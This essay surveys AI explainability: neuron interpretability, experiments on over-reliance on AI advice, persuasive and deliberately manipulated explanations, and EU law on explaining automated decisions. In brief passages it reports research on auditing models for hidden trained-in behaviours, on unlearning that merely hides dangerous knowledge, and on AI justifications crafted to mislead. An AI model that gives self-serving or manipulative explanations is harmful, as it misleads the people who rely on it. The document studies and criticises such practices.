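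Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these generally stood for related concepts, so researchers could still interpret them.

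Other researchers are unconvinced that this changes much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

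Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be about right, because a network can have readable parts and still be a black box. Being able to read each of the lender's five thousand trees doesn't explain the refusal. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

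### Who could use a readable neuron?

A refused applicant couldn't do much with 286,000 labelled neurons. The lender can more easily find out which facts counted against the applicant by changing the application and running the model again. The labelled neurons could help an expert acting for the applicant. If a neuron that responds to the names of poor neighbourhoods was active during the decision, and switching it off turned the refusal into an approval, that would be much stronger evidence than anything the model wrote about itself. It still wouldn't show whether the lender was entitled to consider the neighbourhood. The expert would also need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

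Someone who asks a chatbot for help usually wants to know whether the answer is right. The chatbot's reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to help with this. If a model writes out a proof or a tax calculation, the user can check each line, and how the model found it doesn't affect whether it is correct. Faithfulness matters more when the user can't check the answer and has to judge the model instead, as with a recommendation to hire one candidate over another. Labelled neurons might one day be used to warn users that a model is guessing or flattering them, but users would have to trust whoever built the warning.

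Safety researchers have the most to gain, because they want to find behaviour that a model's own account may leave out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Most of the methods they examined for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons were less effective at detecting harmful text, where they generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

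Finding a hidden behaviour is easier than showing that there is none. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so if 3% of them could not be interpreted, the share Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, about 40,000 would remain unexplained. A dangerous aim might also depend on a combination of neurons that each look harmless.

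## How does the way an explanation is delivered help or mislead people?

Even if better methods make explanations more faithful to the models they describe, people who read them can still make bad decisions. A loan officer who knows exactly why a model recommends refusing a loan still has to judge whether to follow the recommendation. Researchers study such judgements by giving people a task and an AI system's answer, showing some of those people an explanation as well, and counting the correct decisions. They also look for over-reliance, which is following the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. A useful explanation would reduce at least one of these without increasing the other.

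### What honest explanations do to decisions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave visual puzzles to 27 master's students in science and engineering. Each puzzle showed shapes that followed hidden rules, and the students picked the missing panel from eight options. They first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few sentences from a language model or a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the AI. The students knew the AI was right about 76% of the time.

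The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. The one-point drop could easily be chance, but the explanations clearly brought no large gain. The students' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation, so the explanation left them surer of their answers but no more accurate. The increase was small, and since the explanation always came last, some of it may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

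The same team then tested 100 students in separate groups of 20. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the forms of help. Students who read a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences in correction rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

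Many earlier experiments had made explanations look more useful, partly because of the AI systems they used. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In almost all of them, the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

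Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. People and AI together did better than either alone. But explanations helped no more than showing people how confident the AI was, because explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

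Unchanged average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the lender's model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Without explanations, the officer follows 60 of the right recommendations and overrules 12 of the wrong ones, making 72 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 64 of the right recommendations and overrules 8 of the wrong ones, again making 72 correct decisions. The officer is as accurate as before but now follows 12 of the model's mistakes instead of 8. If those mistakes fall mainly on one group of applicants, that group is less protected from them.

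### When do explanations help?

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave ten LSAT questions to 80 students in four groups. The AI was right about six of the questions. This time, explanations written by a language model helped considerably:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
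| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but the students still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems because a reader can compare each step of an argument with the question, but has to turn a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Their experiments differed in the AI model used as well as the type of problem, so they can't show that this is why the results differed. Bansal and colleagues, whose study supplied the human experts' explanations in the table, had found no such benefit on LSAT questions. The newer explanations may have been better, or the gain may have been overestimated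 because the groups had only 20 students each.

A more general explanation for over-reliance is the effort needed to check an answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn. Vasconcelos concludes that people decide, in effect, whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. If an AI draws its route through a maze, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall, but if it lists the same route as thirty turns, checking it may take as long as solving the maze, and many people will just accept the answer.

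Motivated experts can also fail to check an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians used written descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether patients' respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw heat maps.

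The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Advice from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference is too uncertain to count as an improvement, because the true effect of the heat maps could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

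The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour said the difficulty was that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". In the pneumonia project of Caruana and colleagues, doctors noticed that a model treated asthma as protective, but they were checking the model for faults and the graph was labelled "asthma". A clinician reading a heat map is trying to diagnose a patient rather than find faults in software, and has no label to explain a coloured patch over a collarbone.

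Other medical results also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second gain was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but the AI's advice was correct in every case, so anyone who accepted all of it would get a perfect score and the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance.

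Explanations seem to help when readers can use them to check the answer and have the time, knowledge and motive to do so. Otherwise, readers tend to treat them as a reason to agree. A loan officer can check "this applicant moved last month" by looking at the application or phoning the applicant, but would find it much harder to check "the applicant's overall profile resembles those of borrowers who defaulted".

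The way an explanation is presented can also affect how likely people are to check the AI's advice. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted either only the words that supported the AI's verdict or the words for and against it. People were less likely to follow wrong advice when they saw both. If a review began with praise and ended with a complaint, someone who saw only the praise highlighted might stop reading before the complaint.

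*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied explanations according to how much each person trusted the AI at the time. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, each completing 30 problems with a simulated assistant. When doctors trusted the assistant a lot, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When they trusted it little, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Giving people reasons for the advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high reduced over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38%. Making people pause before answering also reduced over-reliance. But participants had to report their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not estimate it reliably from behaviour alone, so the method is not yet practical in an ordinary workplace.

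Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when it is right. The experiments tried many kinds of help, which had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five, and no clear effect in six. Methods that made people think for themselves or consider a second opinion tended to help, while explanations that listed influential features or similar examples generally made no difference. All but two of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers. Raees and Papangelis also warn that trust is not evidence of sensible reliance, since someone can trust a system because it is agreeable. A lender that asks its staff whether explanations increased their trust will therefore not learn whether the staff catch more mistakes.

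### Explanations written to persuade

Honest explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasive ones are much worse, using 320 people recruited online. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil would pass a class. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

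The style of the explanation made no significant difference to how accurate people's decisions were, though those who read the extreme version took longer to decide. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version did not significantly increase reliance, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, as in the example of the loan officer.

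A plain tone also did well in an experiment about deliberate deception. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) imagine an attacker who can change how an AI justifies its answer but not the answer itself. They showed 205 people 40 questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

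In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. When they did, their average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, it averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Explanations that resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and apparent evidence, earned the most trust. Flattery and emotional appeals usually earned less.

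The near-tie covers only the cases in which people credited the explanation. Over all the questions, they trusted wrong answers less than correct ones. Fan and colleagues measured trust, not decisions. Every answer also came with some explanation, so nobody knows how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one. The result is still worrying for people who consult an AI because they don't know the subject. A ban on pushy language wouldn't protect them, since the most effective explanations didn't sound pushy.

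Li and Yin's (2024) *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* provides the clearest evidence that someone can steer decisions through explanations. The study's four tasks were estimating people's incomes, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text. Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to AI advice with feature attributions, and trained a model to predict those responses. They then used the model to design attributions that would push new participants towards chosen decisions, without changing the AI's recommendations. Nearly 1,200 people took part in the comparisons, some of whom saw ordinary attributions from LIME or SHAP instead.

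In one version, the researchers tried to make people's decisions less fair, for example by leading them to overestimate men's incomes and underestimate women's. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure of errors in the tasks on income, reoffending and biased text, but the evidence for toxic text was weaker. In another version, they used the same technique to steer people towards decisions that were probably correct, and accuracy improved significantly in the same three tasks. Participants rated the designed attributions about as useful and transparent as the ordinary ones, whether the purpose was harmful or helpful. Asking people whether an explanation seems all right is therefore a poor way to detect manipulation.

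### Misleading people without an obvious lie

An organisation can mislead people without a model of human behaviour. Fairwashing is the use of an explanation to make an unfair system look fair. For example, a lender might refuse people because of their postcodes but cite only their debts. Li and Yin cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who misled people into trusting a model by leaving sensitive features out of its explanations.

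A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no reason. For example, "We declined your application because it did not meet our lending requirements" is true of every refusal, so the applicant learns nothing from it. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) cite work by Malin Eiband and colleagues and warn that a firm could use placebo explanations to win trust and hide harm. They also cite the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who argued that people tend to accept explanations without paying much attention when nothing requires them to think. The word "because" may therefore be enough to make an applicant believe that a refusal was carefully considered.

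Misuse is hardest to detect when an explanation contains only true and informative statements. The applicant with 550 points would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt or £6,000 more income. A lender that also owns a debt-management company has a reason to mention the debt, while one that earns commission from a training college has a reason to mention the income. Either explanation would pass any test of faithfulness to the model. The lender has the same freedom with feature attributions, because the choice of baseline can change which feature appears most important. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call such self-serving choices "explanation hacking". They argue that advice about what a person could change to get a better result is particularly vulnerable to it.

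Advertising could make this temptation much stronger. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible platform where advertisers would bid to appear beside explanations. A rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. The advertisement could be useful, and the income might persuade more firms to offer explanations, which Greene and colleagues say few consumers currently receive. But a firm could earn more by choosing the explanation advertisers would pay most to appear beside. It could also attract more bids by adding unnecessary features to an explanation, creating what the researchers call a "spam explanation".

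Spam explanations would make readers worse off even if every feature in them was relevant to the model. Suppose Python alone would have been enough to get the applicant the interview, but the explanation recommends Python, a management certificate and better Spanish. The explanation is true, because the applicant would have got the interview with all three, but they might spend a year and several thousand pounds on courses they didn't need.

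### Pitfalls and dark patterns

Ehsan and Riedl distinguish explainability pitfalls from what designers call "dark patterns", which are features built to trick users, such as a hidden button for cancelling a subscription. An explainability pitfall is an unintended and unexpected harmful effect of an explanation.

In one experiment, people watched videos of three robots carrying supplies across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed only numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, but they were unlabeled, and participants didn't know what they meant.

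The researchers had included the numbers in good faith and didn't expect them to impress anyone, but participants with and without a background in AI trusted them more than was warranted. Those with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking, and thought they might be able to use them later even though they couldn't understand them at the time. One said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Those without one took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot must be clever.

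Ehsan and Riedl point out that someone who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. A company can also arrive at a deceptive design without anyone planning to deceive. Suppose 1,000 people are refused loans, 50 of them because of errors in their records. The lender tests a new letter against its old one and keeps the one that leads to fewer complaints. With the old letter, 40 of the 50 notice the error and complain. With the new one, only 10 do. The staff may sincerely believe the new letter is clearer, but it leaves 40 errors uncorrected instead of 10.

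Intention affects how much blame the lender deserves, but it is hard to prove and makes no difference to the applicants who should have got loans. A fairer rule would treat the effect as a pitfall until the lender has evidence of it, and as a dark pattern if the lender then keeps the letter because it saves money. This would give companies a reason not to look for evidence, so they would also need a duty to check how their explanations affect people.

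Ehsan and Riedl recommend designing explanations that make people reflect rather than accept, for example by asking them what would happen if some fact were different. They also suggest training designers and users to recognise pitfalls. The maze studies suggest this approach has a limit, because reflection takes effort and people may skip it when little is at stake. Such explanations seem better suited to a loan officer's difficult cases than to every decision the officer makes in a day.

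### When does choosing an explanation become manipulation?

A common view is that manipulation exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, whereas honest persuasion gives them reasons they can assess. Persuasion is not wrong in itself. A lender that prints "Check this figure, because it decided the result" in bold is trying to influence the applicant, but it directs their attention to something they can verify.

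A defender of the self-serving lender could reply that every explanation must simplify, and that every simplification suits some readers better than others. The defender could argue that if selecting facts is manipulation, then all explanations are manipulative and the word no longer distinguishes some from others.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because some omissions matter much more than others. The recent move lowered the applicant's score by ten points, but they would have been refused anyway. Leaving it out of the letter will rarely change what an applicant should do, unless they never moved and the record is wrong. Leaving out the income is more serious. An applicant who is about to start a better-paid job might spend £4,000 on clearing a debt when they only had to wait for their first pay slip. A reasonable test of an omission is whether the reader would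 probably act differently if they knew the missing fact. A lender can't foresee everyone's circumstances and will sometimes fail this test by accident, but it can foresee that many people's incomes will change.

Truth is the most obvious standard for an honest explanation, and it rules out fairwashing that relies on false statements. The helpful version of Li and Yin's experiment is a harder case. The attributions made people's decisions more accurate, so they would be excellent explanations if accuracy were all that mattered. But they didn't describe how the AI had reached its recommendation. The researchers shaped them to produce a particular decision, and required only that they seem to support the AI's recommendation overall.

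There are good reasons to reject them anyway. The designers already had an estimate of the correct decision, so they could have shown it to people openly instead of disguising it as an account of the AI's reasoning. People could then have asked where the estimate came from and how often it was wrong. Participants also couldn't distinguish helpful or harmful attributions from ordinary ones, so people who accept being steered this way for their own good can't tell when the steering starts to serve another purpose.

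An explanation should be relevant to what its reader is trying to do, as well as true, since even a placebo explanation can be true. This standard rules out the refusal that cites "lending requirements". It also rules out spam explanations, because an applicant who wants an interview needs to know the least they have to do to get one. But it doesn't settle whether a lender should mention debt or income when a change in either would have been enough. The lender could mention both, or ask which one the applicant is more likely to be able to change. The standard is also easy to abuse, because a lender that gets to define the reader's purpose can choose one that is easy to meet.

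When several explanations are true and relevant, the provider can be open about why it chose the one it gave. An explanation is probably manipulative if it would stop working once readers knew why it was chosen. A lender could write, "We mention your debts because this is the smallest change in pounds that would have led to approval. A higher income would also have been enough." It would be reluctant to write, "We mention your debts because our sister company can help you with them", or "because people who read this seldom complain".

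The same test gives a sensible result for explanations that adapt to the reader. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant gave people reasons against its own advice when they trusted it too much. It could have told them, "You have been accepting most of my suggestions, so here is a reason why this one might be wrong," and they would probably still have benefited. The steered attributions would fare worse if readers were told that these didn't describe the AI's reasoning and that someone had chosen them to produce a particular answer.

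None of these experiments tested whether such notices protect people, and they may not. O'Neill's distinction between disclosing and communicating suggests that readers may ignore a standard paragraph about how the lender chooses its reasons. Appearing open might even increase trust, as the robot's meaningless numbers did. Disclosing the policy for choosing explanations probably does more good when journalists, auditors and competitors can see it than when it appears only in letters to individuals.

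People also need to be able to question an explanation. A loan applicant who can ask "What if I earned £6,000 more?" and get an answer from the model relies much less on the facts the lender chooses to give. Applicants should also be able to dispute a fact with someone who has the power to change the decision. This corrects honest mistakes as well as manipulation, without anyone having to prove what the lender intended. But people ask questions only when they suspect something or want to know more, and they may be entirely satisfied with a fluent, neutral and wrong explanation of a subject they don't understand. If a chatbot answers the applicant's questions, each answer is also another chance to persuade them.

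For decisions about loans, jobs or benefits, the most important standards seem to be that an explanation is true and that people can question it, because together these let people discover what a short explanation left out. Outsiders have a harder time enforcing relevance and openness, although lawmakers can settle some questions of wording and layout in advance.

A lender can test its loan refusal letters before sending them. For each version, it could ask 200 volunteers to imagine that they were refused a loan, give them the letter and a file of their supposed finances, and plant an error in half of the files. It would then count how many volunteers noticed the error and how many wrongly disputed a correct record. If one letter helps 70 of the 100 people with errors notice them and another helps only 30, the lender should prefer the first, even if volunteers say the second was clearer and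 made them trust the lender more.

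## What must be explained under the law, and in what form?

Lenders have little reason to test their refusal letters carefully unless the law gives them one. In the European Union, the main law on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. For years, lawyers disputed whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

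The dispute arose because the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation", but recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws and don't create duties themselves. Article 15 is binding, but it requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system.

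In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people no right to the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. Some national courts interpreted the right to information generously. In three rulings in April 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court granted most of the information a group of drivers had requested about the algorithms of Uber and its competitor Ola, as discussed in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

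### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

CK asked the credit firm for an explanation, although it was the phone operator that had turned CK down. A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA supports this approach. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the credit firm could say it had decided nothing, and the phone operator could say it didn't know how the score was produced.

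Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It didn't explain how it had calculated the score from the data, and claimed that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. The information it did give was also suspect, because the score it sent CK indicated very good credit, while its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

CK won in court early on but got no more information. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, the firm appealed, and in October 2019 a federal court held that it had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, then declined to do so because it thought the firm had already explained enough, though the firm had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose.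 The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when a firm treats everyone aged 30 to 39 alike

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the federal court's judgment.

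### Why a formula isn't enough

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

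The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant", while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

An organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a concise and accessible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A lender that sent a refused applicant all five thousand of its decision trees would still break the rule. An organisation is not excused from this duty because its model is complicated.

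The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A letter that gives too many credit cards as a reason does not comply if the model never considered them. If the Vienna court finds that Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the score it sent CK, the company must also explain why.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell soon after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. For example, the lender could tell the applicant who scored 550 that they would have scored 650 without the high debt, and so would have got the loan, because the model deducts 140 points for low income and high debt together but only 40 for low income alone.

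That sentence alone would probably not be enough. The applicant must also be able to understand which data the lender used, so the lender should disclose in the letter that income and the recent move counted too. If a lender wants to hide the role of income because its sister company manages debts, the judgment makes that harder. But it doesn't settle which change the lender should mention first when several would have reversed the decision.

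The judges dealt with errors in the data separately. Under another part of Article 15, people can obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them and check whether the data are correct. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts may need this right more than an explanation of the model. A letter containing both the data and the explanation would serve the applicant best, but the GDPR doesn't require an organisation to send one unasked.

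CK also wanted to check the explanation, and the judgment is less helpful for that. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. That was reasonable for the form of the explanation, since few customers could use the formula. But the formula and the other people's scores would have helped CK's lawyer or an independent statistician find out whether a short, readable explanation was false.

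### When can a company keep its model secret?

Austrian law generally denied people the right of access when access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests on each side have to be weighed case by case.

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores that the Austrian expert wanted. A company can't use either interest to justify telling the person nothing.

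This procedure is a good way to stop a company from deciding alone what it can keep secret. An authority could compare a one-page explanation with the full formula and report whether they match, without showing anyone the formula. But it would need staff who could do this, and CK's experience suggests that the check could take a long time. Most people who were refused a cheap phone contract would have given up before reaching a court.

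### What a Dutch regulator expects

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how to apply these principles. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two kinds of explanation that organisations would have to provide.

A general explanation covers how the organisation makes its decisions, including the categories of data it may use and how much each factor usually counts. The organisation should provide it without being asked, normally before the decision, for example while someone is filling in an application. A personal explanation covers one decision, including the data used, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as risk scores, and the connection between the data and the outcome. The person has to request it, and the organisation normally has a month to reply.

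The general explanation resembles Vredenburgh's proposal to publish rules so that people can plan. Someone who reads that a recent move lowers the score could apply for a loan before moving. The personal explanation is more useful for finding a mistake.

The authority recommends giving explanations in layers so that readers don't face everything at once. The first layer would tell the person what the decision was, what it means for them, which data mattered most and what rights they have. They could then click through to a fuller account of how the algorithm treated their case.

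The wording also has to be clear. The Dutch data protection authority cites an Amsterdam court that objected to "may", "could" and "possibly". A lender that writes "your debts may have affected the result" leaves the applicant unsure whether they did. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports an example from the authority's draft in which someone receives a letter with the explanation that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The authority would have the lender write instead that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest effect.

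A Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He couldn't use either fact to get the next loan, but together they gave him grounds to allege discrimination.

The authority is much stricter about models it considers opaque, such as large neural networks. According to PPC Land, the authority thinks no current technique explains these models well enough for automated decisions. Organisations should therefore work out whether they can meet their duty before using such a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque models are unlikely to comply.

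This goes further than the Court of Justice did. The Court suggested that stating what would have changed the result could be enough, and a lender can check such a statement even for an opaque model. The Dutch authority accepts such comparisons as a technique but warns that organisations may need to add more. If a model has thousands of inputs that interact, one true counterfactual leaves out most of how it works. But CK's right exists to let people contest decisions, and one is sometimes enough for that, as the Finnish case shows. The conclusion that opaque models can't be explained therefore seems too strong to apply to every decision.

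The authority makes a stronger case when it rejects a language model's own account as an explanation. Its example is a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, and then says that 3 times 3 is 9. This supports the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. A lender that used a chatbot to refuse applicants and write their letters would therefore need other evidence that the letters gave the real reasons.

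The authority would let an organisation shorten an explanation to protect secrets or prevent gaming only if the organisation can point to a specific risk. The organisation would also have to tell the person that it left something out and why, which would at least let them ask a regulator to look into it.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. That month, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens promised in a workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, to publish the guidance later in the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so organisations can treat the draft as a sign of what the regulator expects, but not as settled rules.

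The authority can already punish poor explanations under the GDPR. In August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without telling the drivers enough about it (Monterie, 2026, *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op*).

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the model's score and then refuses the loan, the article may not protect the applicant. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, covers some of these cases.

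Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to an explanation of a decision made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower, for example, would ask the bank rather than the company that built the model.

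The right applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in hiring, education, migration and credit assessment, but not to those for critical infrastructure. Other laws may limit the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike the GDPR, the Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A scorecard that the lender's staff wrote by hand may not count as an AI system, though a fully automatic refusal based on it would still come under the GDPR.

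The wording doesn't make clear how much the bank has to explain. "The main elements of the decision" could mean only the applicant's income and debts, or also the bank's reasons for counting them. The bank must also explain the "role of the AI system", so the applicant can learn whether the officer followed the score automatically or used it as one consideration among several, which the applicant may not be able to learn under the GDPR's right.

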